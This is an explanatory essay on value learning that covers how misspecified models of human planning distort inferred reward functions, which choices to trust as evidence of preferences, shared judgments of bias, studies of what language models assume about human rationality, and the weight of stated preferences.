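Any learned or assumed planner will be somewhat inaccurate, which is known as misspecification. Whether this matters depends on how fast errors in the inferred reward grow with errors in the planner. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the usual models tolerate. A model that assumes perfect planning tolerates none. A model that assumes noisy rationality tolerates some, since a wrong value of β does not change how it ranks all possible ways of behaving. This model also correctly identifies the best way of behaving for anyone who, in every situation, picks the best option more often than any other. The walker who gives in to temptation does not meet this condition at the door of the doughnut shop.

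No standard model tolerated a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward function, but left the question open. They returned to it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a measure of distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all behaviour identically and can reach 1 when they rank it in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate proved that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate does not guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two reward functions are nearly unrelated. The same holds for errors about what actions lead to.

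The park example shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer thinks that the walker discounts by 2 per cent a minute, when the true figure is 1 per cent. The inferred reward function could include a bonus of 980 for entering the park and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it a minute later. At 2 per cent these cancel, so they do not affect the fit. At 1 per cent the penalty is worth 990 on entry, so every visit to the park has a net reward of −10. This is much larger than the reward for a café meal (2) or a doughnut (1), so an assistant that planned with the correct discount rate would go to great lengths to keep her out of the park.

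Small errors in the observed behaviour can do similar damage. With β = 1, a walker who values the café 0.01 more than the doughnut chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred ranking. The reversal is harmless if she hardly cares which she gets, but the same choices could come from a walker who cares a great deal and chooses very erratically.

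Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too have a worst case: when actions can vary continuously, someone can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still lead the observer to a badly wrong reward. But to construct such a person, they had to change her behaviour at precisely the actions that the observer happened to record. Under milder conditions they prove that

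expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

where the error in the model is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. The result requires that exactly one reward function fits best, and that raising the reward for something never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this second condition.

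Their bound also covers the wrong discount rate, but it can be very weak. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and the discount rates from the park example, it limits the error in the model of behaviour to 400, on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour and 1 is already a considerable difference.

The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging. They had ten people play a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate the players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Its inferences became steadily more accurate as the planner it assumed moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation of the players.

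Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward function, and that two reward functions can be numerically close but rank behaviour in opposite ways. Neither problem arises in the landing game, because the only unknown is the pad's position, a single number, so the reward function cannot include a hidden bonus in a park. The two results are compatible. A slightly wrong planner does limited harm when the reward function has only a few adjustable parts, but somebody has to choose those parts, and that choice may exclude the true reward function.

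### What mistakes can reveal

With an accurate model of someone's mistakes, an observer can learn more about their preferences than if they made no mistakes. The naive walker's lapse showed both that she preferred the café to a doughnut and roughly by how much, whereas an unbiased walker who goes to the café shows only that she prefers it.

Chan and colleagues tested how general this is by simulating eight kinds of departure from perfect planning in small random environments. For seven of the eight, an observer who knew about the bias could infer the rewards better than from perfect behaviour, at one or more strengths of the bias. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who looked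 only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her, which gave the observer about half of the missing information.

The advantage disappears when the observer gets the bias wrong. Treating these simulated people as noisily rational could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess about their rewards. In many cases, though, a rough model still did better than noisy rationality. For example, the observer could assume the right bias at the wrong strength, or mistake a driver who looks only a few steps ahead for one who discounts the future steeply.

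## Trusting only simple, familiar or low-stakes choices

If a person seldom makes mistakes in certain situations, an observer may not need to model all her mistakes. The observer assumes that her choices in those situations reveal her values, infers her reward function from them, and ignores or gives less weight to what she does elsewhere. In the walker's case, an observer might trust the choice of café she makes at her front door and ignore the doughnut.

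This assumption settles Armstrong and Mindermann's question only for the trusted situations, where it rules out planners that ignore what she values or work against it. What we infer about her values then depends on which situations we trust. The usual candidates are simple, familiar or low-stakes choices. People often treat these as the same, perhaps because some choices, such as buying a cup of coffee, are all three.

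### Where the criteria go wrong

Someone who has made a choice many times knows what she will get, which is a reason to trust familiar choices, but repetition may also damage her judgment. A man who has played the same slot machine most evenings for ten years may value the game more than the money and the evenings. His playing could also reflect damaged judgment, even though each play is familiar, simple and costs him only a dollar. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, cite evidence that repeated use of an addictive drug makes the brain's system for linking cues to rewards malfunction when cues associated with the drug are present. They would judge an addict's welfare by choices made away from those cues, such as commitments made in advance. If slot machines have a similar effect, the man's recent choices to play are worse evidence of his values than his early ones.

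It is also unclear how to measure familiarity. At almost any time of day, the walker would choose the café for her evening meal, but she may make most of her actual food purchases at a counter, where she can smell the food. Bernheim and Rangel raise this problem for present bias in general. They add that a person may choose best in a rare situation, for instance if she understands the facts only when someone presents them in an unusual way.

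People feel less fear and pressure when the stakes are low, but they also have less reason to take care. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, calculate that a typical shopper who spends $1,000 on a product and ignores its 10 per cent sales tax ends up only about $5 worse off, so many people would sensibly not work out the tax. Under noisy rationality, choices between nearly equal options are also close to random. A long record of small purchases averages out random errors, but if a shopper always takes whatever is at eye level, that habit will look like a strong preference for the products shelved there.

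Relying only on simple choices can exclude good evidence of a person's values, although it seems safer because a person can hardly misunderstand a choice between two plain options. Suppose a nurse spends two years deciding whether to retrain as a carpenter. She takes an evening course, works out the lost income, talks to people who have done it, and then goes ahead. Her decision is complicated, unfamiliar and high-stakes, so all three criteria would count against it. Most people would still consider it better evidence of her values than anything she buys at the supermarket. Long deliberation has its own risks, such as family pressure and a reluctance to waste the effort already spent, but the difficulty of a decision doesn't make it a mistake.

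Discarding complicated choices can also remove the information needed to resolve a conflict among simple ones. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. These choices form a cycle, so they don't identify a best drink. But if she picks tea when offered all three, she no longer always rejects tea when cocoa is available. Tea is then the only drink that no other drink consistently beats. Bernheim and Rangel use an example of this form to show that a more complicated choice can break the cycle.

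### Deleting suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel instead use choices only if the person understood her options. They exclude a choice when there is evidence that she overlooked some of the options, forgot relevant facts or wrongly predicted the consequences. For example, American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be run over. The evidence for excluding a choice comes from psychology, brain research or a simple test of what the person knew, not from the choices.

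The remaining choices then determine what is better for her:

x is better than y if she never chooses y in any trusted situation that offers both

Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation never forms a cycle if the trusted situations cover every finite set of options. It also never ranks another available option above the one she chose in a trusted situation. On this account, a mistake is a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts her choices in trusted situations.

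The method must distinguish the options from the conditions in which she chooses. If "a doughnut when I can smell it" and "a doughnut when I can't" were different options, no two of her choices could conflict, and none would be a guide to any other. This is the degenerate pair that rewards her for whatever she did. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if somebody else chose for her. A red car would still be red, so its colour is part of the option, but there would be no moment at which she decides, so the timing of her decision is part of the conditions. They accept that other analysts may make the distinction differently.

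Trusted choices can still conflict. At the front door the walker prefers the café, and at the shop door she prefers the doughnut. One observer might trust the earlier choice because temptation has not yet set in, while another might trust the later one because people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". If both choices stay in the trusted set, neither meal counts as better, and the assistant has no instruction to follow. Bernheim and Rangel also describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Either taking the jam or taking nothing could be best for him.

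Reaching a verdict requires discarding one of the conflicting choices, but the walker seems to understand both meals well. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives no reason to ignore her choice at the shop door unless the smell distorts what she expects from a doughnut.

They also avoid claiming that the surviving choices reveal underlying preferences. On their view, choices deserve respect because they are choices. Anyone who wants to infer a reward function has to add the claim about underlying preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises the idea that each person contains a rational agent whose true preferences economists can recover by removing errors.

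### A tax that shoppers forget

In some cases it seems obvious which situation to trust. Most American shops leave sales tax off the price on the shelf and add it at the till. For three weeks in early 2006, Chetty and colleagues added tags showing the full price, including the 7.375 per cent tax, to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket. They compared sales of these products with sales of other toiletries in the same store and with sales at two similar stores nearby.

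Sales of the tagged products fell by 7.6 per cent relative to the comparison groups. Based on shoppers' responses to ordinary price changes, a price rise as large as the tax would have cut sales by about 11.7 per cent. Shoppers therefore normally responded to the tax only about 35 per cent as strongly as to an equal price rise. The estimate is somewhat noisy. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the experiment had taken place in other weeks, stores and product groups, they found a fall at least as large about 7 per cent of the time for quantity and 4 per cent for revenue.

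The new tags might have put people off, so Chetty and colleagues also examined beer taxes in American states between 1970 and 2003. Excise tax is included in the shelf price, while sales tax is added at the till. An excise increase that raised the price by 1 per cent cut beer consumption by 0.87 per cent, but an equivalent sales tax increase cut it by only 0.20 per cent, and by less once the researchers allowed for the state of the economy. Ignorance doesn't explain the difference, because three-quarters of the 91 customers they questioned at the supermarket knew the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer could say correctly whether seven out of eight products were taxable.

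Chetty and colleagues assume that people choose what is best for them when they can see the full price, and they set aside choices made when part of it is hidden. This is plausible because shoppers have to pay the tax either way, and a tag that includes it changes only whether they think of it. Trusting familiar choices would have wrongly favoured those made with ordinary tags, since shoppers had seen these all their lives and the new ones for only three weeks. The stakes were the same with both. Trusting simple choices gives the right answer here, but only because the new tags include a tax that shoppers would otherwise not add up themselves.

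The assumption covers only one error. If a shopper sees the full price of a face cream but buys it because she believes an absurd promise on the jar, the method will still count the purchase as what she wants.

### People whom the default does not sway

Often no way of presenting a choice is clearly the right one to trust as evidence of what people prefer. A pension scheme must either enrol new employees unless they object or leave them out unless they apply, and many people accept whichever default they are given. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) trust the choices of certain people rather than the choices made in certain situations. They assume that anyone who would choose the same option under both policies prefers it.

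The data come from a large American company that switched to automatic enrolment in 1998. Before the switch, 49.1 per cent of new employees joined the pension plan, and afterwards 85.9 per cent did. No employee faced both policies, so no individual's record shows whether the default would have changed their choice. But if a default only ever moves people towards the default option, those who joined without automatic enrolment would also have joined with it, and the 14.1 per cent who opted out would also have stayed out without it. Together these two groups make up 63.2 per cent of employees, and 77.7 per cent of them (49.1 out of 63.2) prefer to join.

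The other 36.8 per cent go along with the default, so their choices don't show what they want. Extending the result to them requires an assumption about how being easily swayed relates to wanting a pension. Goldin and Reck try several:

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They want the same as the others | 78% | 78% |
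| They want the same as others of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Among similar employees, they are the ones with least at stake | 56% | 69% |

The second row is probably wrong, because groups with more employees who ignored the default also had a stronger preference for joining. The last two rows are harder to choose between because both fit what the employees did. Their estimates for the people whose wishes are in doubt differ by 15 percentage points.

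An experiment could narrow the gap by helping some randomly chosen people decide more carefully. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for customers deciding whether to let a company use their data. Without help, 75 per cent ignore the default, and 53 per cent of those prefer to share. With help, 95 per cent ignore it, but only a quarter of those who needed the help to ignore it prefer to share. People swayed by a default can therefore have quite different preferences from everyone else, and the experiment would show this as long as the help doesn't change their preferences.

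The basic assumption also fails when an error persists under both policies. An employee who always wants her money now will stay out of the plan under either policy, and the method will treat this as her considered preference.

### Giving demonstrations different amounts of trust

A machine-learning system can discount a choice instead of deleting it, by giving it a low β in the noisy-rationality formula. *Robots That Know What to Ask* applies this to people who teach a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table by guiding it with their hands. Four things matter: keeping the mug upright, staying close to the table, and keeping away from a laptop and from people. A teacher who concentrates on not spilling the coffee may pass the laptop at all sorts of distances. The method therefore uses a separate β for each feature:

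P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θ is how much the teacher values that feature, and β is how reliably she attends to it. Only the product of β and θ affects the prediction, so demonstrations alone cannot show whether a teacher cares little about a feature or often fails to attend to it. For example, a teacher with θ = 4 and β = 0.25 behaves exactly like one with θ = 1 and β = 1.

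The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the teacher which one it is unsure about, and asks her to demonstrate again with that feature in mind. The learning program then fits one set of values to both batches. It gives the guided demonstrations a high β and the earlier ones a low β for that feature, and does the reverse for the other features.

The researchers tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. They scored the paths the robot rated best after teaching, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best paths available. These paths improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. They got worse by 0.018 when it asked for more demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed the teacher its current attempt.

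Most of this advantage came from the weighting, which assumed that people had attended to the feature the robot asked about. When the researchers gave every demonstration the same β, the guided ones made the robot worse too, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The guidance did change what people did, and the assumption was reasonable, since most participants reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named.

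The researchers had also told everyone to care about all four features, and they made sure the robot always named the right one. Outside the laboratory, a teacher who doesn't mind how close the mug comes to the laptop might keep it well away just because the robot mentioned the laptop. With a high β on that feature, the program would wrongly infer that she values the distance, when she was only being polite. The researchers suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters to her.

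### From small choices to large ones

People most want guidance on unfamiliar, high-stakes decisions, and the trusted choices provide the least evidence about these. Suppose a woman regularly pays $2 to save ten minutes on her way home, which implies that she values her time at $12 an hour. She now has to decide whether to take a job that would leave her 1,000 fewer hours a year with her children. If every hour is worth the same to her, a pay rise of more than $12,000 a year makes up for the loss. If the first few hours are worth $12 each and later ones far more, even $100,000 may not. Both reward functions fit every small choice she has made, so an observer who trusts only small choices cannot tell which is correct.

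Bernheim and Rangel's definition of "better" fails here. Suppose no trusted situation offers both the new job and the old one. Then she never chooses either job in a trusted situation that offers both, so each counts as better than the other. Their framework excludes this case by requiring trusted situations to cover every finite set of options, but an observer who deletes all large decisions no longer meets that requirement.

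Giving less weight to large decisions avoids the contradiction, and some proposals for combining a person's preferences similarly give less weight to those about extreme situations. But where small choices provide no evidence, as with the job, the observer would still have to base its answer on the large decisions it trusts least.

Other people's choices could fill the gap. For people with severe dementia, whose own choices may all be suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who can still decide well. The woman's assistant could look at parents who faced the same offer and thought it over carefully. It would have to assume that she wants what they want, as Goldin and Reck assume that other employees share the preferences of the decisive ones. But parents who resemble her in pay, age and daily habits may still differ from her in how much they would give up for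 time with their children.

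## Shared judgments of what counts as a mistake

Other people can supply verdicts as well as choices. Most people who hear about the daily smoker would conclude that this person values quitting and keeps failing at it. Armstrong and Mindermann saw such judgments as a possible way forward from their own result. The argument has four steps:

1. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake.
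2. These judgments often agree.
3. People cannot have learned to judge this way from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits countless planner-reward pairs, whether a human or a machine is watching.
4. People must therefore share some assumptions that did not come from observation, and a machine with the same assumptions could reach the same verdicts.

The resulting normative assumption favours whichever planner-reward pair people would generally find the more sensible explanation of a person's behaviour. It rules out all three degenerate pairs and the sign-flipped pair, since nobody would seriously suggest that the walker sets out for the café because she hates it. It gives no way to choose between explanations when people disagree about which is more sensible.

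The third step still seems to hold even though people have more to go on than what others do. Parents tell children which acts are silly, but what a parent says is also behaviour, which the child has to interpret. Everyone also knows some of their own wants from the inside and can imagine that others are similar, but this is already a normative assumption. If people rely on it heavily, their judgments will probably be least reliable about those least like them.

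### A theory of what does not matter

Anchoring is probably the clearest case of agreement. *Three anchorings* points out that almost everyone sees a bias in the experiment with social security numbers and chocolates, and that nobody thinks people really value paying a price close to a number they have just heard.

Armstrong keeps the effect on the price and changes its cause. In one variant, the seller compliments some customers and insults others, and the insulted ones offer less. In another, a broadcast also shows the whole exchange to the world, including what each customer decides to pay. Armstrong would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. *Three anchorings* adds a case where one batch of chocolates is delicious and the other disgusting. People would pay more for the delicious ones,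 and hardly anyone would call that a bias. Apart from the original experiment, these cases are predictions about what customers would pay and what onlookers would think.

An observer cannot tell from prices alone which influences on them are biases. In *Anchoring vs Taste*, someone watches a film scene and then says what she would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one version of the scene, a wheel stops at £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character bites into the bar and shows whether it contains nuts. She offers £1 after seeing the low number or the bar without nuts, and £3 after seeing the high number or the bar with nuts. To call only the wheel's effect a bias, an observer must already believe that nuts matter to the value of a chocolate bar and that the wheel does not.

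Armstrong concludes that a theory of error consists mainly of judgments about what does not matter, and that the rest is logic. We don't count it as a mistake when someone prefers cereal to curry at breakfast but curry to cereal at lunch, because we think the time of day matters to what people want to eat. If her preference changed with the colour of the bowl, we would suspect a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel had the same difficulty in separating a person's options from the conditions in which she chooses.

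People may get their sense of what matters from the stories they tell about themselves. Armstrong suggests that in these stories, people explain much of their behaviour by a few large emotions, such as shame and joy, and dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks they could lose without changing much. An insult affects a customer's pride, so its influence on the price seems genuine. The anchoring experiment uses a meaningless number in a calm room, so no emotion explains the price. Armstrong admits that this account is vague and that the details would vary between people and cultures.

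### When inconsistency is not an error

Economists have a more formal test of irrationality, called a money pump. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay 10 cents to swap any drink for one she prefers. She starts with cocoa, pays for coffee, pays again for tea, and pays a third time for cocoa. She now has the drink she started with and 30 cents less, and a trader could repeat this until her money ran out.

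However, if she enjoys swapping, she has paid 30 cents for three swaps she enjoyed. People pay for fairground rides that end where they began, and an observer who did not know rides are fun would think the operator was exploiting them. The money pump therefore proves an error only if we assume she does not care about the swaps themselves. This assumption is reasonable for hot drinks, but it is another judgment about what does not matter.

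Tests of consistency usually also assume that a person has the same information each time she chooses, but the way someone presents a choice often conveys information. For example, people like a medical treatment more when told that 80 per cent of patients survive than when told that 20 per cent die. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but speakers are more likely to mention a treatment's death rate when that rate is higher than other treatments'. A listener who hears the death rate can therefore sensibly infer that the treatment is worse than others, though this inference will be wrong in an experiment that assigns the descriptions at random.

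A study of hiring tested this explanation. One applicant had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar computer language, while the other had written 70 but had lower grades. People who saw both applicants offered a higher salary to the one with more experience, whereas people who saw only one offered more to the one with better grades. Psychologists had treated this reversal as irrational. The researchers asked these people how much experience was typical, and their answers depended heavily on which applicants they had seen. The researchers then gave these estimates as background information to other people, who each judged a single applicant. The reversal appeared again, so people's inferences about typical applicants were enough to explain it.

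This defence does not work for every supposed bias. For example, people learn nothing about chocolate from their own social security numbers. But the study does show that experts can agree that something is a mistake and be wrong because they overlooked what people had learned.

The remaining premise is that the person has a complete ranking of her options. But someone may have no settled view about which of two very different jobs is better for her. If she picks one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, neither choice has to be a mistake.

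### Where judgments diverge

People also disagree about problems with no missing information. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example, a pair of choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

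Under the standard theory, no reward function allows both choices. Let u(1) and u(5) be the values of $1 million and $5 million to her, and let nothing be worth 0. Her choices then imply:

First choice: u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5), so 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5)

Second choice: 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1)

These two choices contradict each other under expected utility theory, in which anything the options have in common should not affect the choice between them. The two problems differ only in a part that both options share, which is an 89 per cent chance of $1 million in the first problem and of nothing in the second. Someone might reply that the shared part does matter, because ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain million.

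Armstrong and Mindermann report that people in a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky disagreed about which behaviour was rational. When the researchers argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. Judgments also vary between cultures. In 1984 Miller found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour, and attributed them to different conceptions of the person rather than to differences in knowledge or experience.

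Even one person's judgments are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values, and that people often fail to notice their own biases. They conclude that any particular choice of planner-reward pair would also reflect the culture and personality of whoever chose it, and even how they were asked.

The assumption that people agree on what counts as a mistake therefore holds for anchoring and most everyday lapses, but not for many of the cases where a system would most need guidance. Even the walker's preference is fairly hard to judge, since onlookers who saw three of her outings split almost evenly over which meal she preferred.

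### From shared to justified

Even complete agreement about what counts as a mistake would not prove the judgments correct. People see the same optical illusions because they have similar visual systems, and they may share assumptions about motives because these help them predict what their neighbours will do and cooperate with them. An assumption could help people do this without identifying what is good for anyone.

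Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, replies that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world, and that people instinctively choose much the same interpretation. On this view, the comparison with illusions fails because a ruler can show that two lines are equally long, but no instrument could show that everyone has misjudged what the walker wants. Agreement would then not make the shared interpretation true, but it would give us a practical reason to use it, since people are likely to recognise and accept the results.

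People also revise these judgments. Teachers once widely treated writing with the left hand as a fault to correct. Few do now, mostly because people came to think that it doesn't matter which hand a child uses. A system that treated one year's consensus as final would therefore preserve the errors in that consensus. It is also unclear whether such judgments merely reflect a culture.

These shared judgments may also apply only to minds like ours. *Anchoring vs Taste* describes an artificial agent that offers the same prices as the woman watching the film but works differently inside. The number on the wheel becomes part of how the agent represents the chocolate, while the nuts change the price it offers without becoming part of that representation. The essay accepts that, for this agent, the number's effect on the price reveals a preference and the nuts' effect is a bias, but adds that such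 an agent would not be human.

### Giving the judgments to a machine

Labelled examples are the most direct way to supply shared judgments. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, suggests labels such as "anchoring, as in this scenario, is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". The second label rules out the sign-flipped twin, because a planner that pursues the opposite of what a person values is not even weakly rational.

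The information a label contributes can be calculated. In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, a number and a description both affect how much someone bids for chocolate. Six combinations of biases and rewards produce exactly the same bids, so choosing one takes log₂(6), or about 2.6, bits of information beyond the bids. In three of the six, the number biases the person, and in the other three she likes bidding close to it. Labelling anchoring a bias rules out the last three and so supplies one bit. It doesn't supply the remaining 1.6 bits, which concern the description, since that might also be a source of bias or might make the chocolate more enjoyable.

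Real people have hundreds of biases, so labelling each one by hand would take a long time. Armstrong hopes that a system that already understands human concepts might need only a single instruction to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. But the system would also learn the errors in the research. For instance, if the collection included the early studies of job applicants, the system would wrongly conclude that people were being irrational when they were drawing a reasonable inference.

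Both methods rely on what people say. If people can mislead others about what they want, they can also mislead them about which statements are misleading. If someone else does the labelling, their assessment of the first person's biases will reflect their own.

### What language models have picked up

Large language models learn from human writing, much of it about what people want and where they go wrong, so they may already have absorbed the shared assumptions. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models from 2024, all much weaker than current ones.

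The researchers first used 9,831 problems that each offered a choice between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each. The researchers asked the models to predict what a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the simple rule of taking the higher average payout. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions matched neither people nor the rule well. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were closer to people's real choices.

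People can have good reasons not to maximise their average winnings. Someone who needs $5 for her bus fare may sensibly choose a sure $5 over an even chance of $11, although the gamble is worth $5.50 on average. A system that expects everyone to maximise average winnings is likely to misread her caution, so such departures matter for inferring values whether or not they are mistakes.

In a second experiment, the models ranked 47 choices made by an imaginary person according to how strongly each suggested that she liked red. She might, for example, take one red sweet instead of a bag with a blue one and a green one. Liu and colleagues compared the results with rankings by people in an earlier study, and GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human one. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's ranking was closer to the human one (a correlation of 0.87)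 than to that of the closest theoretical model (0.74).

This is good evidence that a machine can learn to interpret choices as people do, but what it learned is less encouraging. For the sweets, the human ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with a theoretical model built on noisy rationality. If people generally interpret one another's choices this way, they share an assumption that makes the daily smoker's repeated lapse look like a preference.

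However, the task may make onlookers seem more naive than they are, because they saw only single choices by a stranger, with no temptation or false belief involved. The people who watched the walker's outings knew more about her and readily suggested temptation as an explanation. Liu and colleagues did not test the models on stories like hers. They also did not ask people to predict the gambles, though they cite evidence that people expect others to be less swayed by risk than themselves.

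Newer models may resemble people more closely in some respects. Marginal Revolution's *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) presents a working paper in which Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in income, lifespan and other features. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model could not have copied them.

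This may show only that the model is good at finding the majority view. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the longer of two lives. Two people picked at random would agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always gives the majority answer would agree with a random person 70 per cent of the time, without any information about that person. It would also be wrong about everyone in the minority.

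Other results from 2026 are mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. On questions of preference, the answers became more human-like as the models became larger or more advanced. On questions of belief, the advanced large models often gave the rational answer instead. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, finds systematic differences between models and people and advises caution about using models as substitutes for human participants. All three studies measured what models choose, which is weak evidence about whether they can recognise a mistake, since a person can avoid a bias and still fail to notice it in someone else.

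### An optimistic and a pessimistic scenario

Whether a few labels are enough depends on how cleanly preferences, beliefs and biases separate. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario they separate well, and a few examples give a system roughly the right idea of each. The system can then use that idea to learn more about preferences from other human writing, such as psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, and can allow for lies and exaggeration.

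More text does not help a system that has no prior understanding of what people want and how they go wrong. Such a system could treat every book as just another human action, and conclude that the author was perfectly rational and simply wanted to write those words. Armstrong gives the example of a remark by Herodotus that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To learn anything about human preferences from this, a reader has to consider whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and what has changed since. All of that requires the prior understanding that the system lacks.

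In the pessimistic scenario, the three categories are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. For instance, the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. *What are biases, anyway?* adds that the word "bias" covers many different things. Anchoring looks more like a taste for nuts than like hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one had expected it. A system might therefore form categories that fit every labelled example but go badly wrong elsewhere, and each correction would make them reliable in only slightly more cases. Greater intelligence would not solve this, just as a perfect learner would still fail to recognise cats if its training pictures were mislabelled.

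People can interpret one another, so a system might try to find and copy the part of human thinking that does this. Armstrong replies that the same two scenarios arise again. That part may be just as entangled with the rest of human thinking, in which case nobody could identify it without already understanding how people interpret each other.

The concept of a preference is useful for prediction, which is one reason for optimism. When hockey teams change ends after the first period, an observer who knows what each team wants can immediately predict that both will start shooting in the opposite direction. A system that learns to predict people well is therefore likely to develop something like this concept. But the sign-flipped model, in which teams hate scoring and their planners pursue what they hate, makes the same prediction, so people would still need to tell the system which of the two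 they mean.

The results with sweets also favour optimism, since the models matched human judgments without labels made for that task. But in the pessimistic scenario, models fail in unfamiliar cases, and inferring that someone likes red sweets is a very familiar kind of judgment. A better test would use situations that people agree about but that are unlike anything in the training text. These become harder to find as models train on more of what people have written.

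## What people say they want

Asking the walker whether she wanted the café or the doughnut can't distinguish between the planner-reward pairs that fit her policy. Her answer is one more action covered by that policy, so every such pair already predicts it. Suppose she says that she wanted the café and gave in. Most people would believe her unless they suspected her of lying, but other accounts fit her answer too. On the greedy account, she says this because saying it was worth 1 to her at that moment. On the sign-flipped account, her planner works against her values when she speaks as well as when she walks, so she reports the reverse of what she values.

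An observer can learn about her values from her answer only by assuming that sincere answers about what a person wants are a special kind of evidence, which the person's other actions do not provide. This normative assumption has three versions.

The boldest assumption is that what people say they want is true. If she says she prefers the café, the observer discards every pair in which the doughnut is worth more to her. This removes the sign-flipped twin and the zero reward. Her remark that she gave in also removes the reward for doing whatever she did, because under that reward she has never made a mistake. But the assumption fails when she contradicts herself. At the front door she says she wants the café, and at the shop door she says, just as sincerely, that she wants a doughnut.

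A more careful version of the assumption is that answers are true under stated conditions, for instance when the person is calm, understands the question and gains nothing by lying. The observer can then ignore one of the conflicting answers, much as Bernheim and Rangel ignore suspect choices. Both approaches share a difficulty, since somebody has to decide whether a circumstance such as the smell of frying dough disqualifies an answer or a choice.

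The third version allows that answers can be wrong but gives them more weight than choices that conflict with them. Suppose each visit to the doughnut shop doubles the odds that the walker prefers doughnuts, while her statement multiplies the odds for the café by 50. If the odds start even, they favour the café by 50 to 32 after five visits, but favour doughnuts by 64 to 50 after six. With these weights, a week of cigarettes would outweigh a smoker's stated wish to quit. Any fixed weight has this problem, because a lapse repeated often enough will outweigh anything the person has said about it. The observer could cap the total weight of repeated choices, or give more weight to certain statements, such as expressions of regret, but can't tell from behaviour where to set the cap or the weights.

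### Who decides which answers to believe

People lie, exaggerate and deceive themselves, so a system that learns from their answers needs a way to identify which ones to discount. Armstrong objects to solving this by training the system on statements that people have labelled as honest, false or biased, because the labels are human statements too. He makes the same objection to labels for biases. If a man says "I am not racist" and adds that he was telling the truth, but he is deceiving himself, the second statement is no more reliable than the first. Checking the labels would require more labels, which would have the same weakness.

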